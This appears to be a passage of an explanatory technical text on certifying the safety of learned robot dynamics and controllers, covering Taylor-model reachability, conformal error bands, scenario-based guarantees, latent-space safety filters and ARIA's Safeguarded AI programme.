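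Suppose x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the tool must compute the range of x² − 2x. Treating x² and 2x as independent intervals gives −1.39 to −0.59. A Taylor model instead writes x as 1 + 0.1z, with z between −1 and 1. Then x² = 1 + 0.2z + 0.01z², and the tool can replace the last term with the interval from 0 to 0.01. Subtracting 2x = 2 + 0.2z cancels the 0.2z terms and leaves −1 to −0.99, which is the exact range.

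For continuous motion, the tool must also cover the states between time steps. If the state changes at the rate f(x), then

x(t) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds.

The tool chooses a polynomial for x(t), guesses an error interval and puts both into the right-hand side. The guess is valid if the resulting error lies inside the guessed interval. Otherwise, the tool tries a wider interval.

For example, let f(x) = −x, and let x start between 0.9 and 1.1. For the next 0.1 seconds, the tool might try the polynomial x(0)(1 − t) with an error within ±0.01. The right-hand side then differs from the polynomial by −0.001 to 0.0065. This interval fits inside the guessed error range, so the enclosure holds throughout the 0.1 seconds. The tool can keep the narrower interval and move on to the next time step. The chain of enclosures from successive steps is called a *flowpipe*.

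### Joining Taylor models to network bounds

DiffReach propagates linear bounds through networks, but requires the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope. Two parallel bounds are equivalent to a linear Taylor model, in which the shared slope gives the polynomial and the gap gives the interval. For a ReLU whose input z ranges from −0.5 to 1, the parallel bounds are 2z/3 and 2z/3 + 1/3.

DiffReach alternates between bounding the controller's output and enclosing the motion, as in the ACAS Xu analysis. Similar tools turn a Taylor model into plain intervals before bounding the network, but DiffReach keeps the linear part throughout, which preserves the dependence of the control on the state. The same approach works when a neural network models the dynamics.

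The tool keeps only linear terms and a limited kind of quadratic term, so every set has the same number of coefficients and a graphics processor can handle many sets at once. The tool was about 100 times faster than standard CROWN over ten steps on a randomly initialised network with three layers of 96 neurons. CROWN's enclosures were slightly tighter because it bounds all the steps together.

Shen and Chou also tested six quadrotors linked by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables in total. Enclosing 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor. On average, the enclosure was 1.37 times as wide in position as the set found by running 100,000 samples. The enclosure was looser for a ten-joint arm with 40 state variables. In one coordinate of the arm's hand, it was 0.84 wide, while the sampled set was 0.48 wide. Splitting the starting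 set into 512 pieces reduced the enclosure's width to 0.74 and took 0.39 seconds.

The two tasks with learned models were pushing a T-shaped block, with five state variables, and planning a quadrotor's path, with three. For the quadrotor's full motion, which has 12 state variables, the researchers used standard equations instead of a learned model.

### Training models and planning with them

Shen and Chou train a dynamics model to minimise

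prediction error + λ·log(1 + total width of the reachable sets),

where λ sets the importance of narrow sets. Training lengthens the horizon step by step while shrinking the box of starting states. This produced much tighter enclosures with only slightly worse predictions.

Narrow enclosures can also be misleading, because a model that damps disturbances more strongly than the real machine will have narrower reachable sets. Only the prediction error term penalizes this mismatch, and it covers only the recorded trajectories, so the model could be too stable elsewhere.

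Over a horizon five times the original, 42% of the enclosures of a quadrotor's neural control loop became infinitely large. Splitting the starting set along the roll, pitch and yaw angles reduced this to 24%.

Their planner samples many sequences of actions, encloses the states each could reach, and penalises sequences whose enclosures touch an obstacle. It carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, then plans again. In simulations with large disturbances, it succeeded more often than a planner that ignored reachable sets and used an ordinarily trained model. But because the planner only penalises contact with obstacles, it would still act on the best sequence if every enclosure touched one, whereas a shield would switch to a backup.

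The planner also ran on a real Kuka robot arm pushing the T-shaped block, producing about ten plans per second. Shen and Chou describe this test as qualitative. The training data for the block came from a simulator, so the difference between model and reality includes the simulator's errors.

They state that their guarantees are relative to the learned dynamics, and suggest adding a statistical error bound. They start their enclosures from a box around the measured state, which they intend to cover sensing errors, disturbances and model errors. However, the model can introduce new errors at every step, and the initial box does not account for these.

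### How a one-step error grows

Let g(x) be the next state that the model predicts when the policy acts at x, and let f(x) be the machine's true next state. Suppose they differ by at most ε at every state the machine visits, and that g has Lipschitz constant L. If both start from the same state, let e_k be the distance between them after k steps. In the next step, the model's inaccuracy adds at most ε. The existing distance grows by a factor of at most L, because the prediction starts from a slightly wrong state. Therefore

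e_{k+1} ≤ ε + L·e_k.

Since e₀ = 0, repeating this K times gives

e_K ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(K−1)) = ε(L^K − 1)/(L − 1).

If L = 1, the limit is simply Kε. The table uses a one-step error of 0.01.

| L | Error limit after 20 steps | Error limit after 50 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | 11.6 |
| 1.2 | 1.9 | 455 |

With L = 0.9, the system *contracts*, meaning nearby states move closer together at each step. Each step shrinks the old errors and adds a new one, so the total error never exceeds ε/(1 − L) = 0.1.

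Over long horizons, improving the model's accuracy helps much less than contraction does. With L = 1.2, the error bound for a model that is ten times as accurate reaches the same value only about 13 steps later. To keep the bound below 0.1 for 50 steps, the model would have to predict each step to within about 0.000002.

Feedback can provide contraction without a more accurate model. Suppose the machine follows x′ = 1.2x + u, apart from an error of up to 0.01 per step. If the planner fixes the actions in advance, L is 1.2 and the bound on the prediction error after 50 steps is 455. If the policy instead chooses u = −0.3x, the closed loop is x′ = 0.9x, so L is 0.9 and the bound falls to about 0.1.

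The verification tool must track this feedback. If it treats x and u as independent, the enclosure widens by a factor of 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 per step and feedback makes the proof harder, which is a practical reason to keep the linear part of a Taylor model. Shen and Chou's planner encloses each sequence of actions without feedback, so it relies on frequent replanning to limit the error.

The same example shows why a box around the starting state is not enough. Suppose the model is x′ = 0.9x, but the machine follows x′ = 0.9x + 0.01. If the starting states lie within 0.05 of zero, the model's enclosure after 50 steps extends less than 0.0003 from zero. The machine is then close to 0.1. A sound enclosure must add the model error at every step:

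R_{k+1} = g(R_k) ⊕ [−ε, ε].

With several state variables, the interval becomes a box. The limit ε must hold in every state the machine can reach, and establishing it requires a separate argument, such as one based on a Lipschitz constant or a statistical test. L is easier to find because g contains only networks with known weights, so a program can compute a bound.

Errors can die away even when L is above 1, and changing the measure of distance can then make a proof possible. In the system x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂′ = 0.5x₂, every initial difference eventually dies away, yet L is 2.5 if distance is the larger of the differences in the two variables. Multiplying differences in x₂ by ten before comparing them reduces L to 0.7. An error of 0.01 in x₂ then counts as 0.1, so the long-run limit on the error, in the new measure, is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33.

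Knuth and colleagues' planner, described earlier, is an extreme case of feedback, because its controller cancels the previous tracking error at every step.

A Lyapunov function can also allow for model error. For the model x′ = 0.9x, the function V = |x| falls by 0.1|x| per step. If the model's error is at most 0.01 per step, V can rise only when |x| is below 0.1. Any interval from −c to c with c at least 0.1 is therefore invariant for the real machine too, so if the machine starts inside the interval, it never leaves.

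### Guaranteed Safe AI and its world model

Some researchers want similar proofs for advanced AI systems that act in the world at large. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a framework with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

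The proposal ranks world models by how well people can justify them. Simulators trained as black boxes, including the neural dynamics models above, rank low. Probabilistic causal models audited by human experts rank higher, and models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws rank higher still.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology do not have such rules. Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about the world's initial conditions. In the error formula, an initial error also grows by a factor of L per step. With L = 1.2, an error of 0.001 in the starting state could become about 9 after 50 steps.

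Supporters reply that a world model does not have to be exact if it represents its own uncertainty. This is like adding an error interval at every step or keeping every model that fits the data. The proof is then sound if the stated uncertainty is large enough. But in a system that amplifies errors, the enclosure may soon include too many outcomes to prove anything useful.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

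The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has a major £59 million programme to develop these ideas, called *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple originally led the programme, and Nora Ammann now directs it.

*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the programme's current thesis, includes several ways to make a world model more trustworthy. The modelling language should represent both known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can quantify. New tools should help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, because when a large proof is automated, humans most need to check its specifications and assumptions. While a system runs, a monitor should compare observations with the model and flag any conflict. As with the car on ice, though, a warning may come too late for a safe response.

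When the programme began in 2024, it aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

AI also improved faster than the programme's leaders expected. They had set aside £18 million to adapt machine-learning models to the programme's workflow. ARIA (2025) said it stopped the selection process for this work because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive by default. The money went to tools for formal modelling and proof instead. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

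ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is now starting its applications with cybersecurity. It is backing eight projects, worth £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. These include work on containing AI agents and on code that runs on millions of Android devices.

Software largely avoids the problem of unknown dynamics because people wrote the rules that programs follow. The programme also covers physical systems, which lack this advantage. For a neural network that controls a power grid, Ammann suggests training a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, that is hard to find but easy to check. Checking it would still require a model of the grid and a bound on the model's error that holds for the real grid.

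## Statistical error bounds from held-out trajectories

Lipschitz constants and norms can be used to bound a learned model's error, but engineers rarely know them. *Conformal prediction* instead computes a bound from the model's errors on trajectories held out of training. This bound holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%, and does not require the dynamics to be smooth.

### An error band from nine runs

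Suppose a network predicts where a cart will stop. An engineer runs the cart nine more times and finds prediction errors of 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14 and 20 centimetres. The engineer then claims that the cart's next stop will be within 20 centimetres of the prediction. This claim has at least a 90% chance of being right.

This holds because, if all ten runs come from the same source, each of the ten errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one exceeds the nine old ones with probability at most 1/10. The argument works for any network, cart dynamics or distribution of errors, although a bad network makes the band wider.

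*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the general method, split conformal prediction. With n calibration runs and a permitted miss rate α, the band extends on each side of the prediction by the kth smallest error, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 runs and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error. With eight runs and the same α, k would be 9, but there are only eight errors, so the band would have to be infinitely wide.

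The method assumes that the old and new runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent runs from the same distribution meet this condition.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as future runs. If the nine runs all happen to go well, the band will be too narrow. The band covers less than 80% of future runs with probability 0.8⁹, or about 13%. An engineer may want 95% confidence that this particular band covers at least 90% of future runs. That takes 29 calibration runs, by a formula in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025).

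### Bands for a whole trajectory

The states within one run depend on each other, so a run of 50 steps counts as one calibration sample. The engineer has the model predict the whole run from its starting state and records the error at every step. This measures the error after 50 steps directly, so the engineer doesn't have to calculate how one-step errors grow.

A safe trajectory has to stay within its band at all 50 steps. The probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the probabilities of a miss at each step (the *union bound*). Keeping that sum at 10% means each band may miss only 0.2% of the time, which requires at least 1/0.002 − 1 = 499 calibration trajectories. If the engineer also uses a separate band for each of 12 state variables, the minimum rises to 5,999.

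Scoring each trajectory by its largest error at any step takes less data. Nine trajectories are then enough for a 90% guarantee. Weighting the errors differently at each step lets the band widen over time, but the weights must come from separate data. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) learns the weights while training the model.

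### ReCORS

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use conformal bands both to train a policy and to certify it. Their method, ReCORS, works as follows:

1. It trains a network to predict the next state, giving more weight to the state variables that matter most for safety. It keeps updating this model with data from the latest policy.
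2. It trains the policy to earn reward while keeping the predicted states, with their error bands, out of the forbidden region. During training, a second network estimates the width of the bands, because gradient methods cannot use the sorted errors directly. The horizon gradually lengthens.
3. When training ends, it runs the final policy on the real system to collect calibration trajectories, and computes a band for each step.
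4. It draws new starting states at random and predicts a trajectory from each. A start counts as verified if the bands around its predicted trajectory miss the forbidden region at every step.

Ma and colleagues used 1,000 calibration trajectories and 2,000 verification trajectories, with α = 0.1. They tried both the union bound and the single weighted score, whose weights they fit on 100 of the calibration trajectories. The two methods usually gave almost the same result.

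ReCORS was tested in seven simulated environments: a cart-pole, a car keeping to its lane, a quadrotor in two dimensions and in three, a two-dimensional quadrotor among moving obstacles, and two Safety Gymnasium tasks, CarGoal and HalfCheetah. In CarGoal, a car uses 72 sensor readings to avoid hazards, and in HalfCheetah, a running robot must obey a speed limit. The baselines were four methods that limit average cost (PPOLag, PCPO, CRPO and P3O) and RESPO, which learns to estimate the probability of a violation.

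On the cart-pole, ReCORS gave useful guarantees for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while no baseline did so beyond about 20 steps (one second). On the two quadrotor tasks with fixed obstacles, the guarantees for RESPO and CRPO lasted about as long as those for ReCORS, but only because their drones stayed almost in place and earned very little reward. In other tasks, including HalfCheetah, some baselines earned more reward than ReCORS but with much weaker safety guarantees.

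### What the certificate is worth

Suppose ReCORS verifies a share x̂ of N random starts. According to the paper's theorem, the probability that a whole run is safe is at least

(x̂ − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ).

The square root allows for the chance that the sampled starts were unusually easy, and δ is the probability that this allowance is too small. With N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.030. Even if every sampled start passes, the certified probability is 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. Checking more starts cannot raise it above 85.5%. At 83% per run, the certified chance that ten independent runs are all safe is about 15%.

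Strictly, multiplying by 0.95 does not account for a misleading sample, which could overstate the share of verified starts by any amount. It is more careful to say, with 95% confidence, that at least 0.970 × 0.9, or about 87%, of runs are safe.

A smaller α would help more than extra starts. With α = 0.01, the theorem gives about 91%, but the union bound over 50 steps requires at least 4,999 calibration trajectories.

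### Average and pointwise coverage

The theorem's proof also requires *pointwise coverage*, meaning that from every fixed starting state, the real trajectory must stay within the bands with probability at least 1 − α. Split conformal prediction guarantees only *average coverage* over randomly drawn starting states. Barber and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

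The gap is especially wide on the cart-pole. The simulator's equations contain no noise and the policy is deterministic, so each start leads to exactly one trajectory. Once the bands are fixed, coverage at any one start is 100% if that trajectory stays inside them and 0% if it does not. Coverage of at least 90% at every start would therefore mean that every trajectory stays inside the bands.

Average coverage still supports a slightly weaker guarantee. Let x be the true share of starts that pass the check. A run can be unsafe only if it begins at an unverified start, which has probability 1 − x, or leaves its bands, which has probability at most α. The probability of a safe run is therefore at least x − α. With pointwise coverage it would be at least x(1 − α). The table compares the two bounds for α = 0.1.

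| Share of starts verified | With pointwise coverage | With average coverage |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 72% | 70% |
| 50% | 45% | 40% |
| 10% | 9% | 0% |

In the last row, the bands might fail from exactly the starts that passed. Replacing x(1 − α) with x − α allows for this and lowers the theorem's figure by α(1 − x). The change is small for a policy that passes from every sampled start, where the figure falls from 82.9% to 82.6%.

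No method can provide useful pointwise coverage without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues cite proofs that a method with pointwise coverage for every possible distribution must produce bands of infinite expected width at almost every start. The system could behave completely differently near any particular start without the data showing it, as with the narrow spike described earlier. The true outcome there could be anywhere, so only an infinite band is sure to contain it.

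A compromise is to require coverage within every sizeable group of starts. To cover 90% of runs in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the starts, an engineer can calibrate for 99% coverage overall. Even if the 1% of runs that miss all fall in one such group, they make up at most 10% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do much better than this if the groups can be arbitrary. Narrower bands are possible if the groups have a simple shape, such as all starts within some distance of a point.

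### Why this is not a hard guarantee

A conformal guarantee permits a share of the allowed trajectories to fail and does not identify which ones, whereas a hard guarantee covers all of them. The earlier example system halves its state at each step, except in a narrow spike that covers 0.25% of the starts between −1 and 1. Suppose an engineer models it as x′ = 0.5x, draws 999 random starts and calibrates for 99% coverage over one step. Two or three of the starts will probably fall in the spike. The 990th smallest error sets the width of the band, which is almost certainly zero.

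That band is valid because the model is exactly right for 99.75% of starts. But a system that starts at 0.305 moves to about 3.15, beyond the limit of 2.

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara et al., 2026) examines what it takes to ensure that every reachable state lies within a distance r of an estimate made from random trajectories. This requires assuming that the dynamics are Lipschitz and that the set of starting states has no thin spikes. The samples must also reach every part of that set with enough probability.

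Even then, the number of samples grows in proportion to (e^{LT}/r)ⁿ, where L is the Lipschitz constant, T the time horizon and n the number of state variables. Their lower bound applies to any estimator that uses independent random samples. If the starting set has the volume of a ball of radius 1, LT = 1 and r = 0.1, then 95% confidence in the worst case requires at least 213 samples for two state variables, about 7 million for six and about 46 trillion for twelve.

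Because conformal prediction accepts a small probability of failure, the number of trajectories it needs does not grow with the number of state variables. Nine trajectories can support a 90% band whether a system has two state variables or twelve. The method also works when a robot's foot hits the ground or a machine switches modes, even if no useful Lipschitz constant exists.

### When the next run is different

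Conformal guarantees assume that future runs resemble the calibration runs. A new policy can break this assumption by taking the machine to different states. ReCORS changes its policy throughout training, so its certificate covers only the final policy, which is calibrated with fresh data. An engineer who calibrates several policies and then picks the one with the best-looking bands also invalidates the guarantee (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, *Conformal Policy Control*, 2026), because that policy may simply have had the luckiest calibration runs.

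The surroundings may also react to the policy. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car passing a pedestrian who moves away from it. They updated the car's plan repeatedly and collected 1,000 runs with each plan, aiming for 90% coverage. When each new plan used the band from the previous one, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds, then recovered once the plans stopped changing much. A band calibrated only once also ended up with coverage near zero.

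Their solution is to widen the band before each update by the maximum amount that the change of plan could shift the pedestrian's path. This kept coverage at the target, but the final band had a radius of about 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the band calibrated only once. The correction also requires Lipschitz constants for the car and the pedestrian, so it again relies on the smoothness assumption.

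In a second test, a drone flew among five others. It began with a cautious band of 8 metres, while the first calibration gave 1.31 metres. To allow for the change of policy, the method set the next band to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres, where 0.6 describes how strongly a change in the band affects the other drones through the policy. By the fifth update, the band had shrunk to about 1 metre. Later, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) added a similar correction for controllers based on barrier and Lyapunov functions, and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) added one for groups of robots.

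Conditions can change even if the policy does not, for example when a robot moves from a simulator to the real world. Hashemi and colleagues ask the engineer for a limit τ on the difference between the distributions of simulated and real trajectories. If τ limits the total variation distance, the probability of any event is at most τ higher in reality than in the simulator. For example, if τ is 0.05, a band that covers 95% of simulated trajectories covers at least 90% of real ones.

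For 90% coverage in reality, the method needs at least 20 calibration trajectories if τ is 0.05, 100 if it is 0.09, and 1,000 if it is 0.099. If τ is 0.1 or more, no amount of data is enough. For example, if a car's calibration runs all took place on dry roads but a fifth of its real journeys are on ice, τ is at least 0.2 and the method cannot provide a 90% band. The engineer cannot determine τ from simulator data, so has to justify its value in some other way.

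Hashemi and colleagues enclose the model's predictions for the whole starting set, so they also avoid sampling starts for verification. They then widen the enclosure by the error band. If the widened enclosure does not overlap the forbidden region, every start passes the check, so x = 1 and average coverage gives the full 1 − α.

An adversary who can choose the starting state can pick one where the band fails, such as 0.305 in the spike example, so average coverage offers no protection. If the adversary can only shift each trajectory by a limited distance, the engineer can widen the band by that distance.

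### Counting safe runs

*Scenario optimization* is an older way to draw guarantees from random samples. It finds the best solution that satisfies a constraint for each sample, then bounds the probability that the solution will violate the constraint for a new sample. O'Sullivan and colleagues show that choosing a conformal band is a simple case of this, where the solution is the smallest number at least as large as every calibration error, apart from a fixed number of discarded errors.

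For a convex problem with d variables and m samples, none of them discarded, the average probability of violation is at most d/(m + 1). Choosing 50 band widths to contain every calibration trajectory is a problem with 50 variables, so limiting this average to 10% requires 499 trajectories, the same number that the union bound requires.

An engineer can also bound the probability of a violation without a model, by counting safe runs. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) uses the scenario result that if N independent runs are all safe, the probability of a violation is at most ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. If all of ReCORS's 1,000 calibration runs were safe, this would give 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of future runs are safe, a much stronger result than 83%.

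However, counting only shows whether runs were safe, while conformal bands also show how close the predicted states come to the forbidden region, which helps train the policy. An engineer can check the same bands against a different forbidden region without rerunning the machine, provided the policy's behaviour stays the same.

Counting safe runs also certifies only the policy that produced them. Cloete and colleagues extend the result to a new policy before anyone runs it. They require that the dynamics and the distribution of starting states stay the same, and that both policies choose actions at random, with the new one making any action at most c times as likely as the old one does. The unknown dynamics contribute the same factors to a trajectory's probability under both policies, so any trajectory of T steps is at most c^T times as likely under the new policy. If the old policy's violation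 probability is at most ε, the new policy's is therefore at most ε·c^T.

If ε is 0.3% and c is 1.05, the bound is about 3.4% for 50 steps and 39% for 100. For 200 steps it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Cloete and colleagues therefore recommend the bound mainly for short tasks. SPoRt enforces the limit by adjusting the new policy's action probabilities at every step, so a tighter guarantee leaves the policy less room to improve.

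Prinster and colleagues also limit how much more likely a new policy can make any action, but they use data from the safe policy to choose the limit. Their method controls the average loss and assumes the environment does not change. They tested it on answering medical questions, where a violation was a false claim, and on designing molecules, where a violation was an unusable design.

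## Forbidden regions in learned representations: camera-guided robots and language models

In all the methods so far, the forbidden region depended on quantities an engineer can measure, such as a distance, a speed or an angle. Some failures, such as sweets spilling out of a bag or a reply that encourages self-harm, are easy to recognise but hard to define with such quantities. Researchers have therefore begun to define them using neural networks. An *encoder* network turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and a classifier marks some latent states as forbidden. The dynamics are also represented only inside a network.

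### The safety value function

The main methods for this use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which Akametalu also used. It starts from a margin ℓ(s) that is negative in the forbidden region and positive elsewhere. For the car approaching a wall, the margin is the distance d. The *safety value* V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts in state s and always takes the best available action. In discrete time,

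V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a))},

where f(s, a) is the next state after action a. The value is the smaller of the current margin and the best value the system can reach in one step.

The car's best action is full braking, so with the weakest brakes V = d − v²/10, which is the car's barrier certificate with the sign reversed. At 10 metres per second and 8 metres from the wall, the margin is 8 but the value is −2, which means the car has not crashed yet but will if it has the weakest brakes.

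The states with a negative value form the *backward reachable tube*, from which no choice of actions is sure to keep the system out of the forbidden region. From every other state, some action keeps V ≥ 0 even under the worst disturbance. A filter that takes such an action whenever necessary therefore gives a hard guarantee that the system will never enter the forbidden region. The states with V ≥ 0 are also the largest set for which any method can give this guarantee.

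The usual solver stores V on a grid, which limits it to about five or six state variables (Derajić, 2026, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*). A latent state can have thousands of variables, so researchers train a neural network to approximate V instead.

### What a neural approximation loses

The network's output does not satisfy the equation exactly, so the guarantee no longer follows. A low average error does not restore it, because a small error can change the sign of a value near zero. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to brake, but the network estimates 8. If the car is 9 metres from the wall, the network gives it a value of 1, when the true value is −1.

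Derajić trains the network to predict only the difference between the margin and the value. For the car, this difference is the braking distance. The network cannot output a negative difference, so the estimated value never exceeds the margin and no state inside a known obstacle counts as safe. But the car 9 metres from the wall would still count as safe.

Training can add another error. To make learning converge, many methods give less weight to the future:

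V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ·min{ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a))},

with γ slightly below 1. Suppose a failure is unavoidable, and the margin is 1 until it happens and −1 afterwards. At k steps before the failure, this equation gives a value of 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.99, the value is positive whenever the failure is 69 or more steps away, so even an exact solution would label the state safe. Filters often intervene at a threshold above zero, which reduces such errors but does not rule them out.

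### A safety filter that works from camera images

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, applied this method to robots guided by cameras. Their latent safety filter works as follows:

1. They train a *world model* on recordings of the robot. Its encoder turns camera images and the robot's own sensor readings into a latent state z, and its transition model predicts the next latent state for each action.
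2. They label the recorded images as safe or failed and train a classifier on the latent states. Its output serves as the margin ℓ(z).
3. They use reinforcement learning to estimate V and to train a safety policy. This takes place entirely inside the world model, so the real robot does not have to fail again.
4. While the robot runs, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow each proposed action. If its value is above a threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the safety policy chooses.

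The filter resembles a shield, but nobody has proved that the safety policy can keep the robot safe.

The researchers first tested their method on a problem with a known solution. A simulated car moving at a constant 1 metre per second had to steer around a circular obstacle, using an overhead image and its heading. The researchers picked 250 starting states from which an exact solution always avoids the obstacle. The latent safety policy avoided it from 240 of them. A policy trained in the same way on the car's true position avoided it from 246, so approximating V causes some failures even without a camera.

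The second test was a simulated arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure, the value function gave a warning at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the toppled blocks at step 28. The table shows the results of 50 runs per method. SQRL is a filter that blocks actions when their estimated risk exceeds a limit.

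| Method | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The third test used a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the arm picked up the bag and spilled sweets. Each latent state had 98,304 numbers. The researchers deliberately trained a policy to grasp the bag by its closed end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter, often most of the bag, and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the filtered spill rate is wide, from about 8% to 55%.

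The same filter prevented spills from Skittles bags in other colours and on a black tablecloth, but failed with stiffer M&M's bags. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder encoded the new bags as similar but the transition model could not predict how they would move. They state that the filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. The filter also protects only against failures that the world model can predict, so the recordings must include some unsafe behaviour.

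Later filters are more flexible. The filter in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) corrects actions smoothly instead of switching to a safety policy, which doubled the robot's task completion rate. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the forbidden region with an image while the robot is in use.

### Dangerous and safe scenes with the same code

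A proof about latent states applies to the real robot only if the latent model's error has a known limit. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, define this limit as a number γ such that

‖E(f(x)) − g(E(x))‖ ≤ γ

for every real state x in some region. Here E is the encoder, f gives the true next state under the policy, and g predicts the next latent state. A latent barrier certificate with a margin proportional to γ then also holds for the real system, as long as no unsafe real state has a latent state that counts as safe.

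An encoder can break this last condition even if the latent model is perfect. Suppose a robot carries a pan, and the encoder keeps the robot's position but discards the pan's temperature. In one run the pan stays cool, while in another it starts 0.01 units above normal, and the excess doubles every second and passes a danger limit of 1 within seven seconds. If the robot stands still, both runs have the same latent states and actions, and the latent model predicts both without error. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) use a similar example in *Latent Safety Filters* to prove that, for some systems, no latent certificate exists and no monitor that reads only latent states and actions can detect the danger.

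They also prove a bound for less extreme cases. The *fiber defect* D is the most by which true safety can drop between a reference state and any other reachable state with the same latent state. If D is finite and the latent certificate does not overstate safety at the reference states, the true safety margin never falls below

−(Lγ/α + D),

where L limits the slope of the certificate and α is the rate at which it lets the margin shrink. A designer can turn this into a hard guarantee by building the extra margin into the certificate and verifying it again. But computing γ and D requires the robot's true state, which is usually unavailable when a robot relies on a camera.

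In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested how much information encoders discard in practice. A ball moved through a simulated maze containing a block whose position varied and was visible in the camera images. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. They compared three encoders, using conformal calibration to set each encoder's safety filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

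| Encoder | Scene pairs told apart | Dangerous actions accepted | Accepted when the block was the danger | Safe actions refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary world model | 0% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 10% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The ordinary world model gave both scenes of each pair almost exactly the same latent state. Its filter rejected the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The filter still met the 2% target, which is only an average over all dangers.

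When the goal was reachable, the ball also reached it more often with the separate encoder (72% of the time) than with the ordinary world model (39%). But even this encoder failed to separate 14% of the pairs. The calibration used random pushes, so the 2% limit does not yet cover the actions a planner would choose.

### Latent Barrier Steering

Zhang, Li and da Silva (2026), in *Latent Barrier Steering*, use a latent code to represent a plan, not the state of the world. Their planner learns from demonstrations that reach a goal in several ways, such as passing above or below an obstacle. Similar codes produce similar paths. When a new obstacle appears, the method works in two stages:

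1. The latent step adjusts the code so that the path it produces stays farther from the forbidden region.
2. The path step moves the individual waypoints until all of them satisfy a barrier condition.

Explicit formulas define the obstacles here, so the forbidden region is not learned. The table shows the share of paths that were safe, then the share that reached the goal, for one new set of obstacles in each of three simulated tasks.

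| Method | Point robot | Robot arm | Maze |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Latent step only | 10% / 100% | 10% / 100% | 20% / 95% |
| Path step only | 100% / 4% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 53% |
| Both | 100% / 82% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 93% |

The latent step finds a useful route but usually leaves part of it inside the forbidden region. The path step makes the route safe, but the route often misses the goal if the path step doesn't have a good one to start from.

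Only the path step provides a certificate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the set of safe codes is invariant, which means only that further adjustments keep the code within the set. They state that this does not certify the robot's physical motion.

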